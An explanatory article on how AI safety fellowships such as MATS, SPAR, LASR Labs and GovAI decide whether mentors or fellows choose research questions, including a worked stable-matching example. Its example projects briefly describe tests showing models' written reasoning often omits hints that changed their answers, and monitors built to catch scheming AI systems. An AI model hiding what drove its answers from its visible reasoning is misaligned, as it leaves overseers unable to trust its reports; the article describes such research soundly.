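# Mentor-assigned and fellow-proposed research questions in AI safety fellowships

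## What does it mean for a mentor or a fellow to supply the research question?

An AI safety fellowship is a research training program for people who want to work on reducing the risks from advanced AI. Each participant spends a few months on a research project under a mentor, an experienced researcher who often works at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute. Programs call their participants fellows, scholars or mentees; "fellow" here covers all of them. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters's audit of 17 programs that bring people into the field, cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026.

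Most of the programs in that audit last less than six months. Pivotal's *Applications open* (2025) advertised a nine-week fellowship in London. MATS, which runs its fellowship mainly from Berkeley and London, has scheduled 12 weeks for the cohort that starts in January 2027. The AI company Anthropic takes fellows for four months, and OpenAI (2026) planned a little under five months for its pilot. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a part-time, remote program that takes five to 20 hours a week for three months. MATS also offers extensions of six to 12 months, and more than 80% of the fellows who apply for one get it, which can give a project time to recover from a slow start.

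Fellows are new to AI safety, but many already have research or work experience. MATS says strong past fellows in its machine-learning track have ranged from undergraduates to senior industry researchers. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, prior machine-learning experience or published papers, and has taken people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. A rule about who should pick the research question therefore has to suit both undergraduates and people who have led engineering teams.

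Mentors supervise the research. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, so they spend most of the week working without their mentor. Many programs also employ research managers, who help fellows plan their work and get past obstacles without directing the research. *About my Job*, an account by a former research manager, describes holding weekly half-hour meetings about progress, goals and well-being, reading many drafts, and preparing fellows to use their mentor's hour well. The job also includes challenging a fellow's plans, though guidance on the research itself comes mainly from the mentor. Jeffrey Heninger, another research manager, describes the role in a MATS recruitment post as somewhere between researcher and teacher. A good research manager can talk a fellow out of a bad question but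 normally isn't responsible for supplying a good one.

### Four decisions inside one choice

Choosing a fellow's research question has four parts, and a different person can be responsible for each: proposing the idea, setting its scope, deciding whether to veto it, and deciding whether to change it later.

An invented project helps to keep them apart. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. People who want to supervise such models would like to read this text to learn why a model did what it did, but that only works if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The person who first suggests finding out whether it does has had the idea.

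Scoping turns a question that broad into a project, with a first experiment, a feasible size and a result that people will recognise. This question already has a standard experiment. The researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question, then gives it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

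Someone has to decide how many models to test, which hints to use and what counts as mentioning a hint. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of AI judges to the search raised it to 82.6%. A stricter AI judge, which required the hint to matter to the reasoning, gave 69.7%. For one model, the gap between measures reached 30.6 percentage points. A definition that a fellow chooses in the first week can shift the headline result by that much, even if the models behave in exactly the same way. The person who scopes a question therefore has a large influence on the answer, even when the idea came from someone else.

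A veto is the power to stop a project, and it can come early or late. At the application stage, MATS has let people apply with their own research proposals but warned that this route is likely to be more selective than applying to a mentor. A mentor can hold a veto too. MATS's *Dave Banerjee* page, for a mentor who works on how to oversee governments' own use of AI, lists two specified projects and the option of the fellow's own project in a nearby area if the fit is good. A late veto is harder to see because nobody has to forbid the project. MATS decides on extensions partly by the mentor's endorsement, so a fellow who sticks with a question the mentor thinks is a dead end may not get the endorsement or the months of funding that go with it.

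Someone must also decide whether to change the question once work has begun. Research projects usually change direction, so this decision may matter as much as the original idea. Mentors also differ most in how they handle it, even within a single program. MATS groups its fellows into streams, each supervised by one or a few mentors. In a stream that builds cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In a stream that builds automated monitors to catch AI systems scheming, every fellow works on the mentor's one project, but the mentor hopes that after a few weeks the fellows will understand it better than the mentor does and have a clear view of where it should go next. The mentor supplies the question in both streams, but a fellow's three months would be rather different in each.

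### A scale with four points

The source of a research question can be placed on a scale. At one end, the mentor assigns the question. Next, the fellow picks one from the mentor's list. Further along, the two develop a question together within the mentor's area. At the other end, the fellow proposes one freely. The table shows who typically makes each of the four decisions at each point on the scale, though individual mentors depart from this pattern.

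| Point on the scale | Has the idea | Scopes it | Can veto it | Can change it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned outright | Mentor | Mentor | Mentor | Mentor on direction, fellow on tactics |
| Picked from a list | Mentor | Mentor drafts, fellow refines | Mentor, by leaving it off the list | Fellow, with the mentor's agreement |
| Developed jointly | Both | Both | Either | Both |
| Proposed freely | Fellow | Fellow, with advice | Mentor or program, by withholding support | Fellow |

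Suppose the mentor *assigns* the chain-of-thought question. On the first morning, the fellow receives a page of instructions that specifies three models, one kind of hint, a fixed set of questions, a definition of "mentions the hint", and a first graph due in ten days. The fellow writes the code, chooses the order of the runs and fixes the bugs. The fellow then notices that the models often mention the hint in their private reasoning but leave it out of the answer that the user sees. (Young found a similar gap, with roughly 87.5% mentioning it in the reasoning and 28.6% in the answer.) The fellow would like to drop the original plan and study this gap instead, so they bring the graph to the weekly meeting, where the mentor decides whether to change the plan.

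With a *list*, the same question might be the third of five one-paragraph descriptions. The fellow reads them all, perhaps spends a few days trying two, and picks this one. The fellow chooses, but only among questions the mentor already thinks worth asking. Listed projects can sometimes change. One MATS mentor from Google DeepMind proposes concrete projects and tells applicants not to expect to work on their own idea. But the mentor also expects to hold a joint selection phase with the company's other mentors, in which fellows can rework the projects on offer. In a MATS stream on mathematical theory, fellows spend time on several problems and should be working almost entirely on one by the third week. Other programs replace the written list with pitches, which are short presentations of possible projects, while fellows are being matched with mentors and projects. At Anthropic, mentors pitch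 projects, and fellows then choose one and shape it with them.

*Joint development* starts from a research area. Suppose the mentor works on monitoring AI systems by reading their reasoning, and the fellow used to be a hospital pharmacist. Over two weeks of conversation, they arrive at a question neither had at the start, which is whether a model's reasoning mentions that a note in the patient's file pushed it towards the drug dose it recommends. A mentor quoted in MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* describes much the same process for research on dangerous physical technologies. The mentor and fellow pick a broad area from a few directions the mentor wants to pitch, then scope a well-defined project together, drawing on the mentor's sense of what is tractable and valuable. The fellow runs the project, and the two adjust it as it goes.

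A fellow who *proposes freely* might start from a criticism in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that tests of this kind usually judge a model's whole response and don't examine the role of each reasoning step. The fellow proposes deleting steps one at a time to see which deletions change the answer. The mentor might reply that the paper has already started on this, that 12 models is too many, and that arithmetic problems would be a cleaner place to begin. The project shrinks to a third of its size, but the question is still the fellow's. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, a three-month program on AI governance, is close to this arrangement. Fellows research a topic of their choice, but they first explore the field for two weeks and settle on a proposal with input from their supervisor.

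A *mentor-assigned question* is one that originates with the mentor, whether the mentor assigns it outright or offers it on a list. A *fellow-proposed question* originates with the fellow, even if a mentor later approves it or reshapes it heavily. Jointly developed questions are hard to classify. A year later, the pharmacist and the mentor may well disagree about whose idea the question was, which makes it harder to compare the two arrangements with data.

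The scale measures where the question came from, not how much freedom the fellow has. A fellow on the monitoring project described above starts with someone else's question but may be deciding its direction by the fifth week, while a fellow who freely proposed a question could spend those same weeks carrying out the supervisor's revisions to it.

### What each side stands to gain

Mentors usually bring a research agenda, which is a connected set of questions together with a view of why the answers matter. LessWrong's *Research Agendas* entry says an agenda can also set out work its writers would like other people to take up, which is roughly what a mentor's project list does. For example, a group that wants to catch dangerous behaviour by reading what models write as they reason might ask whether the text reflects the real process, whether training can teach models to keep things out of the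 text, and how often a human reader would spot a problem. The hint test is one part of that agenda. Someone who knows the whole agenda can say what a disappointing result would mean for the rest of it, but a newcomer who has received only the test probably can't.

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. Chris Olah, who works on understanding the insides of neural networks, describes it in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. The fellow with the odd graph, for example, has six weeks left and needs taste to choose between two options. The fellow could repeat the test on ten more models, which would certainly work and would make a respectable table, or try to find out why the hint drops out between the private reasoning and the answer, which might go nowhere. Olah thinks taste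 is hard to acquire because finding out whether an idea was any good often takes months, so a researcher gets that feedback only a few times a year, and perhaps once in a 12-week fellowship.

Programs that start from mentors' questions hope to save time and avoid poorly scoped projects. Pivotal gave this reason when it began recruiting fellows to specific mentors in 2025, saying projects would be well scoped from the start. GovAI's two weeks of exploration take up a sixth of its 12-week summer, but they may develop fellows' judgement and independence by giving them practice at choosing a question. Fellows who are given a question can skip that step, but they will need the skill eventually. MATS already expects a high degree of autonomy from fellows who continue into its extension. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had published a comparison group, so their results can't show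 which use of the time is better.

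## Which programs take questions from mentors, and which from fellows?

### How a question gets onto SPAR's list

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, requires prospective mentors to propose a research question. For its spring 2026 round, SPAR accepted mentors' proposals until November 30, 2025, and opened applications for fellows on December 17. Work began on February 16. Each mentor therefore proposed a question at least 11 weeks before anyone started on it, and usually before knowing who would work on it.

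Mentors already do a good deal of scoping when they write the proposal. SPAR looks for projects that fit three months of part-time work, with a team no bigger than the mentor can comfortably supervise. The mentor also needs a clear theory of change, an account of how the work would make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. Because everyone works remotely, SPAR normally turns down projects that need a laboratory, even in biosecurity, a field it added in that round.

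How freely a SPAR mentor can propose projects depends on their experience. Senior graduate students, postdocs, academics and professionals at AI labs can suggest anything within SPAR's focus areas. Junior graduate students and MATS fellows have to stay close to research they already do, and undergraduates can mentor only in exceptional circumstances. The fellow in the earlier example, who wanted to delete a model's reasoning steps one at a time, would have to look for a listed project close to that idea when applying. With more of a track record, they could submit the idea as a mentor and recruit their own fellows.

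Some of the listed questions would have been hard for a newcomer to come up with. In SPAR's published list for spring 2026, Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri proposed a benchmark for situational awareness in AI agents, which is roughly how well an agent understands the circumstances it is operating in. The proposal continued work they had begun with other mentees in an earlier project, which an outsider wouldn't have known was unfinished. Charbel-Raphael Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety proposed a project that a well-read policy student might have thought of alone, comparing the risk thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks and drafting a harmonised version.

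Once the list is public, fellows apply to particular projects. Mentors write the application questions and choose whom to take. They can also reject everyone, so a research question can attract applicants and never become a project. In *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!*, agucova (2024) told prospective mentors that a proposal doesn't commit them to anything until they accept someone.

Applicants can show some judgement in scoping a question, although someone else has chosen it. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends that anyone who describes an experiment in an application should explain the reason for it, the data they expect and what the result would add to AI safety. It also suggests searching the list for keywords such as "PyTorch" or "law" to find mentors who want a skill the applicant already has.

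An applicant who cares about only one question is at a disadvantage. In fall 2025, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of getting a place, against 33% for people who applied to between six and ten. The first group did better per application, with about a 9% chance against 5%, if each application is treated as independent. (The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how strong the applicants were.) SPAR advises people not to count on a single project. A fellow who follows that advice may well spend three months on a question that was a fourth or fifth choice.

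SPAR used to screen mentors much less. In 2024, according to SPAR's *Information on being a mentor*, the organisers expected to host every proposal by default and had no application process for mentors. They would contact a mentor privately if a project didn't meet the guidelines, for example because it didn't address catastrophic risk from AI. Mentors had to give only an hour a week, and could let the students manage the project among themselves. Fellows in such a team had no say over the original question, but may have had a great deal of say over everything after it. Mentors now apply and give two to 10 hours a week, and SPAR requires regular written reports from fellows.

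SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025, its first round under Kairos, the nonprofit that now runs it. It offered more than 80 in fall 2025 and more than 130 in spring 2026. SPAR called the spring 2026 round the largest of any AI safety research fellowship so far, and says it didn't change its admission bar for mentors between the last two rounds. Kairos counted 309 fellows in 55 countries for the fall 2025 round, or just under four per project.

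Taking questions from mentors probably makes this kind of growth easier. Each new mentor brings a project, selects the fellows and supervises them, while SPAR's staff handle promotion, administration and funding, including grants of up to $30,000 per project for expenses such as computing. If 309 fellows had each needed help finding a question, SPAR would have needed many more people to help them. But SPAR is also remote and part-time, which keeps down its costs per fellow regardless of who proposes the question.

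### Who writes LASR Labs' questions

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) is a full-time program in which teams of three or four fellows each write a technical paper with a supervisor. It has scheduled its next 13-week round for January 11 to April 9, 2027, with a stipend of £15,000. In the first week, which it calls week 0, fellows study and criticise a handful of possible projects. They state their preferences at the end of the week, and LASR sorts them into teams.

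LASR's calls for applicants don't identify who drafts those projects, but they show that the fellows don't. While recruiting for summer 2024, LASR Labs was still narrowing down its supervisors and projects, and it invited experienced researchers interested in supervising a project to get in touch. The fellows would then evaluate about 12 projects in their first week. The next call, for spring 2025, included testimonials from alumni. One credited the organisers with securing mentors "with well-scoped projects", and another called the proposed projects promising and well scoped. Programs pick their own testimonials, so these are weak evidence that the projects were good, but they are better evidence of where the projects came from, since the alumni had no obvious reason to get that wrong.

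Most likely, supervisors supply the questions and LASR's staff decide which ones to show. LASR says its teams take a project from research question to submitted paper. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people trying to enter the field, describes them as taking it from conception to publication, which can suggest that teams come up with their own questions. LASR's description fits the rest of the evidence better.

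Fellows still have some influence over which questions get studied. LASR listed five research outputs from summer 2024. If each team produced one, about seven of the dozen projects had no team that summer, and fellows' preferences presumably helped determine which. In the 2023 round, everyone worked on one of their top-rated projects.

LASR justifies spending a week this way by arguing that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, so the choice of question is often the decision with the most leverage. It still gives fellows only a handful of options, more or less because learning to spot promising projects often takes years. A week is enough time to compare a few questions that experienced people have already worked out, but probably not enough to come up with a better one.

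### Other programs that start from a list

Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, runs a similar program for policy work called the AI Governance Taskforce. It is remote and unpaid, and takes eight hours a week for 12 weeks. For summer 2026, it advertised its projects under the names of outside experts. Robin Bloomfield of City University, for instance, was listed on a project about how safety reviews of advanced AI could build a shared understanding among the people who have to govern it. In 2025, Arcadia Impact's *Research Team Leads (x4)* advertised paid jobs developing the research questions in consultation with the outside experts and dividing the work among the participants. An expert and a team lead may therefore both have shaped the question before a participant joins.

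Public lists are common enough that an applicant recently used them to survey the whole field. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had published, and sorted them by theme to see which topics the field was prioritizing. When a program publishes a list, applicants usually see the mentors' ideas before anyone asks for theirs, though fellows may still be able to change a project.

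### Programs that start from the fellow's proposal

Fellows in GovAI's Research Track choose their own research questions and have two weeks for exploration. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* keeps this arrangement for the cohort that starts in January. Supervisors and GovAI's research managers help fellows decide which project and what kind of output would be most valuable. Outputs range from journal articles to op-eds, so fellows also have to choose an audience.

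The fellow proposes the question, but several people can influence it. In 2024, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024*, fellows settled on a proposal with input from their mentors and from Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director. GovAI doesn't describe this input as approval, but a fellow three weeks into a first job in the field might find it hard to tell the difference when the director has doubts.

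GovAI also lets fellows choose their own research project in its Washington fellowship, which will next run in summer 2027. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that some fellows took up entirely new topics while others extended their earlier work. Fellows who extend earlier work may arrive with a partly scoped question, an advantage they would lose if they had to choose from a list of mentors' projects.

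GovAI has moved the other way in its Applied Track, which is for projects outside traditional research in areas such as communications and operations. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* invited people to carry out projects of their choice. In *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, GovAI or its partner organisations pitch the projects. GovAI's examples of pitched projects come from summer 2026, when partners including the UK's AI Security Institute submitted some, so the practice seems to have changed before the advertising did. GovAI gives no reason for the change, but one plausible explanation is that applied work needs somebody to use it. A fellow can write a decent paper without a client, but an organisation is unlikely to use a communications plan it never asked for.

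Researchers with more experience can get much more freedom to choose their own questions. MATS, whose main fellowship recruits largely through mentors, also runs a salaried residency of six to 24 months for people pursuing their own long-term AI safety agendas. cleverhack lists pay of $155,000 to $285,000 a year and an intake of up to 30 residents annually, with advisors from AI companies and government institutes. GovAI's Research Scholars hold year-long positions and are free to pursue many different projects. Neither program is a typical fellowship for newcomers, but both organisations also train newcomers, which makes the programs useful for comparison.

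The table covers the programs whose rules are clearest. "Fixed" refers to the starting question, since any project may change direction later.

| Program | Who originates the question | When it becomes fixed | Who can veto it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Mentor | Before fellows apply | SPAR, by rejecting the proposal, or the mentor, by taking no fellows |
| LASR Labs | Most likely the supervisor, with staff choosing which projects to offer | Drafted before the program, chosen at the end of week 0 | LASR's staff, by not offering it, and to some extent fellows, by ranking it low |
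| GovAI, Applied Track | GovAI or a partner organisation | When one of them pitches it | GovAI or the partner, by not pitching it |
| GovAI, Research Track | Fellow | After two weeks of exploration | No formal veto announced; the supervisor gives input |

### What the pattern follows

SPAR's part-time hours explain fairly well why its fellows start with questions from other people. GovAI's two weeks of exploration come to about 80 hours of full-time work. A SPAR fellow who works five hours a week has only about 65 hours over the entire three months, which is less than a search of that length would take. Even at 20 hours a week, the search would take up nearly a third of the project. Arcadia's taskforce is also part-time and also starts with other people's questions.

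Short hours may rule out a proper search for a question, but programs with enough time for one don't always ask fellows to propose their own. LASR is full-time and slightly longer than GovAI's fellowship, and its fellows still choose from a handful of projects.

**Technical or policy research.** GovAI does policy and LASR does technical work, so comparing those two alone would suggest that the field determines who proposes the question. This is plausible because a technical project may depend on code, computing and a method that the supervisor already has, whereas a policy fellow who drops a question in week two has mostly lost some reading time.

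The field can't be the whole explanation. Mentors proposed SPAR's projects in spring 2026 in the same way for technical topics as for policy and governance, which made up about 45 of the projects. Arcadia's governance taskforce also relies on outside experts and team leads. However, both programs are part-time. Of the four programs compared here, the only one that asks newcomers for their own research questions is both full-time and about policy, and four programs are too few to say whether the schedule or the field matters more.

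Organisations seem to hand over the choice of question as they come to trust a researcher's judgement. SPAR doesn't require research experience, and many of its successful fellows have had none. GovAI has no strict requirements either, but expects the most promising candidates to have relevant graduate study, research experience or professional experience. MATS's residency expects the most, asking for people with their own research agendas. SPAR's rules for mentors also give the most freedom to the most senior people.

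LASR is again an exception, because its fellows don't supply the questions even though their experience is at least comparable to what GovAI expects. LASR expects successful applicants to have done some research, worked in industry or started a PhD, and its past fellows include engineers with a decade at Google. But GovAI selects for skill at choosing questions. One of its criteria is judgement, which it defines as the ability to prioritise between research directions, together with good intuitions about which are feasible. LASR asks for technical, research and communication skills, and invites people who want to improve their research taste to apply. An engineer with ten years at Google could be excellent by LASR's criteria and have very little practice at choosing between research directions.

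Team size may account for more of the pattern than any of these. SPAR averaged almost four fellows per project in fall 2025, LASR's teams have three or four, and Arcadia's participants also work in small teams, while GovAI's research fellows each have their own project. If a team of four had to use a fellow's question, three people would be working on somebody else's idea, and the team would have to spend its first weeks arguing about whose idea to choose. A supervisor's question avoids that argument and gives a new team something to start on.

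## How do pitching and matching phases mix the two?

Some programs divide the choice of research question between mentors and fellows. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose and shape them. Anthropic limits the options before mentors pitch, since fellows work on empirical questions that fit the company's overall research priorities and aim for a public result such as a paper. For the first cohort, Anthropic scheduled project selection and mentor matching for March 2025, just before onboarding.

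Fellows can do much of the thinking after a pitch. In one Anthropic project, fellows studied subliminal learning, in which one AI model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers develops the same preference, but only if both models come from the same base model. A pitch for such a project could pose only the broad question of whether traits can travel through unrelated data. Someone would still have to come up with the experiment using owls and numbers, and decide to test whether the base model matters.

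The stream that Anthropic's researchers run at MATS includes a step where fellows pitch ideas back to the mentors, but Anthropic's account of its own fellowship doesn't include one.

### The range inside MATS

The stream described in MATS's *Anthropic* opens with a pitch session, after which fellows have about a week to try out projects and look for reasons why those projects might fail. They then submit their preferences and start on an assigned project in week two. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* says that in a larger version from summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organisations pitched in a single session.

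Fellows in this stream may pitch projects too. Whoever pitches a project is its primary mentor and makes the main decisions at its milestones, a rule that doesn't quite fit projects pitched by fellows. Presumably one of the mentors has to adopt a fellow's idea, which would give the mentors a veto over it.

Other MATS streams leave either less room for fellows' ideas or much more. MATS's *David Lindner* says fellows in the Google DeepMind stream mentioned earlier can rework a listed project but shouldn't expect to pursue their own idea. Another mentor in the company's scheming and monitoring work offers about five projects but will also consider a fellow's proposal if it is well argued, promising and close to the mentor's interests. Redwood Research assigns projects by default but is open to pitches. At OpenAI, most fellows work on something that fits a mentor's ongoing research, and MATS's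 *OpenAI Safety Team* tells applicants that concrete overlap with one or two mentors matters more than broad interest.

In theory streams, mentors and fellows tend to choose the research question through discussion. Abram Demski, who studies when people can justifiably trust AI systems, discusses the current state of the research with fellows and aims to agree on a topic by week two. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that tries to explain mathematically how neural networks behave, mentor and fellow weigh the center's goals against the fellow's preferences. Most fellows there work on several projects, so a poor first choice matters less than it would elsewhere. Fellows have the most freedom in a stream for founders. MATS expects fellows building products or organisations to arrive with rough ideas of their own, and gives them "full freedom" over the direction.

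As recently as the winter 2026 cohort, MATS offered a separate, more selective route for applicants with their own research proposals, but its FAQ for summer 2026 does not mention the option. For winter 2027, everyone who passed the early stages applied to particular streams, a few of which might ask for a research proposal. MATS therefore seems to have closed the separate route, or at least stopped advertising it, so an applicant with a strong idea now has to find a stream whose mentor will consider it.

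### A trial before the match

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. His MATS stream uses a much longer trial than a week of testing pitches. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced a five-week online exploration phase, from February 2 to March 6, 2026, for about 32 candidates, only some of whom would continue into the main program.

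Before that cohort, applicants spent about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice, with an optional long list of suggestions. Nanda assessed their taste in problems, technical skill and writing. The exploration phase began with three part-time weeks of reading, talks and mini-projects, and ended with a full-time, two-week sprint in pairs. Nanda planned to take about eight people into the 12-week research phase, based largely on the sprint.

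By the time Nanda chooses, both sides know far more than they could have learned from an application. This matters because applications tell mentors rather little. MATS (2026), an analysis of its own admissions, compared what applicants had submitted with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the application material explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with how mentors rated them afterwards. (MATS only has ratings for people it admitted, which makes any such correlation harder to see.)

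The trial's two-week sprint takes 64 weeks of full-time work from 32 people, not counting the three part-time weeks. That is about two-thirds of the 96 weeks that eight fellows then spend on research in a 12-week program. Nanda warns that some people find the competition very stressful.

In one earlier cohort, five of the candidates Nanda turned down found other MATS mentors through the exploration phase, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. Arthur Conmy, a mentor at Anthropic who talks through project ideas with fellows, will also interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with (MATS, *Arthur Conmy*).

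### Matching as a formal problem

After the pitches or the trial, someone has to decide who works on what. Fellows prefer some projects and mentors prefer some fellows, but each project and mentor can take only a limited number of fellows. University departments have the same problem with student dissertations, and computer scientists have studied it as student-project allocation.

*Two Algorithms for the Student-Project Allocation Problem* (Abraham, Irving and Manlove, 2007) describes how to match fellows, which it calls students, to projects offered by mentors, which it calls lecturers. Each fellow ranks the projects they would accept. Each project belongs to one mentor, and each mentor ranks all the fellows who would accept at least one of that mentor's projects. Every project and every mentor has a maximum number of fellows. A matching gives each fellow at most one project and stays within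 these limits.

A matching is *stable* if no fellow and mentor would both want to break it. More exactly, a fellow and a project block a matching if the fellow would accept the project, has either no project or a less preferred one, and one of these conditions holds:

- The project and its mentor both have room.
- The project has room but the mentor doesn't, and either the fellow already works with that mentor or the mentor prefers the fellow to the least preferred person they now supervise.
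- The project is full, and the mentor prefers the fellow to the least preferred person on it.

A stable matching has no blocking pairs. If a blocking pair exists, its fellow and mentor have a reason to make a private arrangement, which may displace somebody else. Abraham and colleagues cite the scheme that assigns new doctors to American hospitals, which uses an algorithm that finds stable matchings. The scheme has run since 1952 and was handling about 30,000 people a year when they wrote.

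The first algorithm always finds a stable matching. A fellow without a project applies to the first project left on their list and gets a provisional place. If that puts the project over its limit, the mentor drops their least preferred fellow on that project. If the project is within its limit but the mentor now has too many fellows overall, the mentor drops their least preferred fellow across all their projects. Anyone who loses a place applies to the next project on their list. The algorithm also removes applications that can no longer succeed, and it stops when every fellow either has a place or has run out of projects.

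### Four fellows, three projects and two mentors

Suppose a mentor, Reyes, offers two projects. Hints, the hint test described earlier, has one place. Monitor, which builds an automated check on models' reasoning, has two. Reyes has time for two fellows in total. A second mentor, Lund, has time for two fellows and offers one project, Benchmark, with two places. Reyes ranks the fellows in the order Chloe, Ben, Ana, Dev, and Lund ranks them Dev, Ben, Ana, Chloe.

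| Fellow | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hints | Monitor | Benchmark |
| Ben | Hints | Benchmark | Monitor |
| Chloe | Monitor | Hints | Benchmark |
| Dev | Benchmark | Monitor | Hints |

The algorithm could run like this:

1. Ana applies to Hints and gets the place.
2. Ben applies to Hints. There is only one place and Reyes prefers Ben, so Ana loses it.
3. Ana applies to Monitor and gets a place. Reyes now has two fellows.
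4. Chloe applies to Monitor, which has room for both Ana and Chloe. Reyes doesn't have time for three fellows, though, and drops Ana, the lowest ranked of them.
5. Ana applies to Benchmark, and Lund has room.
6. Dev applies to Benchmark and takes the second place.

Ben, Chloe and Dev get their first choices, and Ana gets a third choice. Ana would much rather have the empty place on Monitor, but Reyes has no time to supervise another fellow. Abraham and colleagues proved that, whatever order the fellows apply in, this algorithm gives each of them the best project they could get in any stable matching.

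In their second algorithm, mentors make offers to fellows instead. This favours the mentors and gives each fellow the worst project they could get in any stable matching. Here it produces the same matching as the first algorithm, so that matching is the only stable one.

Another matching would please the fellows more. If Ana took Hints and Ben moved to Benchmark, three fellows would have their first choice, Ben would have a second choice, and nobody would have a third. But Ben and Reyes would both rather work together on Hints, so that matching isn't stable. How much this matters depends on whether they could act on their preference. A hospital and a young doctor can sign a contract, but a fellow and a mentor need the program to approve the switch, or at least overlook it. A program could reasonably accept some instability to spare Ana the third choice.

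### Adding a fellow's own proposal

Suppose Ana proposes a fourth project, Steps, based on the earlier idea of deleting a model's reasoning steps one at a time. She ranks it first, and nobody else lists it. Every project in this example needs a mentor, so Steps can't enter the matching until Reyes or Lund adopts it.

If Lund adopts it, everyone gets their first choice. Ana works on Steps and Dev on Benchmark, which together use up Lund's time, and Ben and Chloe stay with Reyes.

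If Reyes adopts Steps, Ana still ends up on Benchmark. She applies to Steps and gets a provisional place, but loses it because Reyes has time for only two fellows and ranks Chloe and Ben higher. Even if Reyes thinks Steps is the best idea of the year, the model can't take that into account, because Reyes ranks people rather than projects.

A more realistic version lets mentors rank combinations of a fellow and a project. *Profile-based optimal matchings in the Student/Project Allocation problem* (2014) lists this as one of three variants; in the other two, lecturers rank only students or only projects. Reyes could then rank Ana on Steps above Ben on Hints, while still preferring Ben to Ana for Hints. Ana would get Steps, and Ben would move to Benchmark, a second choice. Ben would have lost a first choice to a project that wasn't on the original list, and might reasonably object that not every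 fellow was invited to propose one.

This variant is also harder to handle. Abraham and colleagues noted that, under the definition of stability then available for it, participants could sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. They left open whether there was a better definition that also allowed an efficient algorithm. A program that invites fellows' proposals may therefore have good reason to settle at least some of them in conversation.

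### Do safety programs use such an algorithm?

No AI safety program is known to use this algorithm or any other that guarantees a stable matching. The University of Glasgow's computing school uses a matching algorithm for dissertation projects, so the idea is practical enough.

Google DeepMind's stream at MATS comes closest at the project level. According to MATS's *Google DeepMind*, the mentors share a list of projects, each with a primary mentor, shortly before the program starts. Fellows read the relevant literature, question the mentors and talk to one another. They then rank their top projects on a form and name any preferred teammates or mentors. The mentors optimise the allocation to "maximally satisfy everyone's preferences", though MATS doesn't specify the method. That aim sounds closer to moving Ben to Benchmark than to insisting on stability.

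MATS also has an earlier match, between fellows and streams. For winter 2027, applicants rank streams, mentors rank applicants, and MATS uses both rankings to make the final match. MATS hasn't named an algorithm for this either. In the summer 2026 round, a stream's highest-ranked applicants got offers and others went on a waitlist, which looks a little like the version of the algorithm in which mentors make the offers. In some earlier rounds, MATS let applicants choose between mentors if several wanted them.

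The standard model also leaves out minimum team sizes and preferences about teammates, which both matter to a fellowship. Google DeepMind's mentors want teams of two or three, but the model allows a project to run with one fellow. Abraham and colleagues considered adding a minimum number of people per project and found that a stable matching might then not exist. They also left open whether an efficient algorithm could find one when it did exist.

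A stable matching can also leave a fellow without a project. Suppose a mentor with time for two fellows offers two projects with one place each. One fellow prefers the first project but would accept either, and the other would accept only the first. If the mentor prefers the flexible fellow, the only stable matching gives that fellow the first project and leaves the other with nothing. Moving the flexible fellow to the second project would place both. Abraham and colleagues defend their definition of stability partly because, under a looser one, the flexible fellow could get the first project by pretending not to want the second. But a program that has already housed both fellows in Berkeley for the summer would probably prefer to place both.

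A program could still borrow parts of the method. Abraham and colleagues proved that the same people go unmatched in every stable matching, so staff can't place an unmatched fellow by switching to a different stable matching. The researchers suggest a second round, in which unmatched students submit longer lists drawn from the projects that still have room. In a fellowship, that round would also be a natural time to ask unmatched fellows if they have their own projects to propose.

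### Crowded streams, thin pitches and third choices

Popular mentors attract far more applicants than they can supervise. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* counts 9,143 applications from 1,059 people to 46 streams in the summer 2026 round, excluding Nanda's. Lee Sharkey's stream received 396 applications and ranked five people, or about one in 79. Gabriel Kulp's received 51 and also ranked five, or about one in ten. SPAR's posted projects are similarly oversubscribed.

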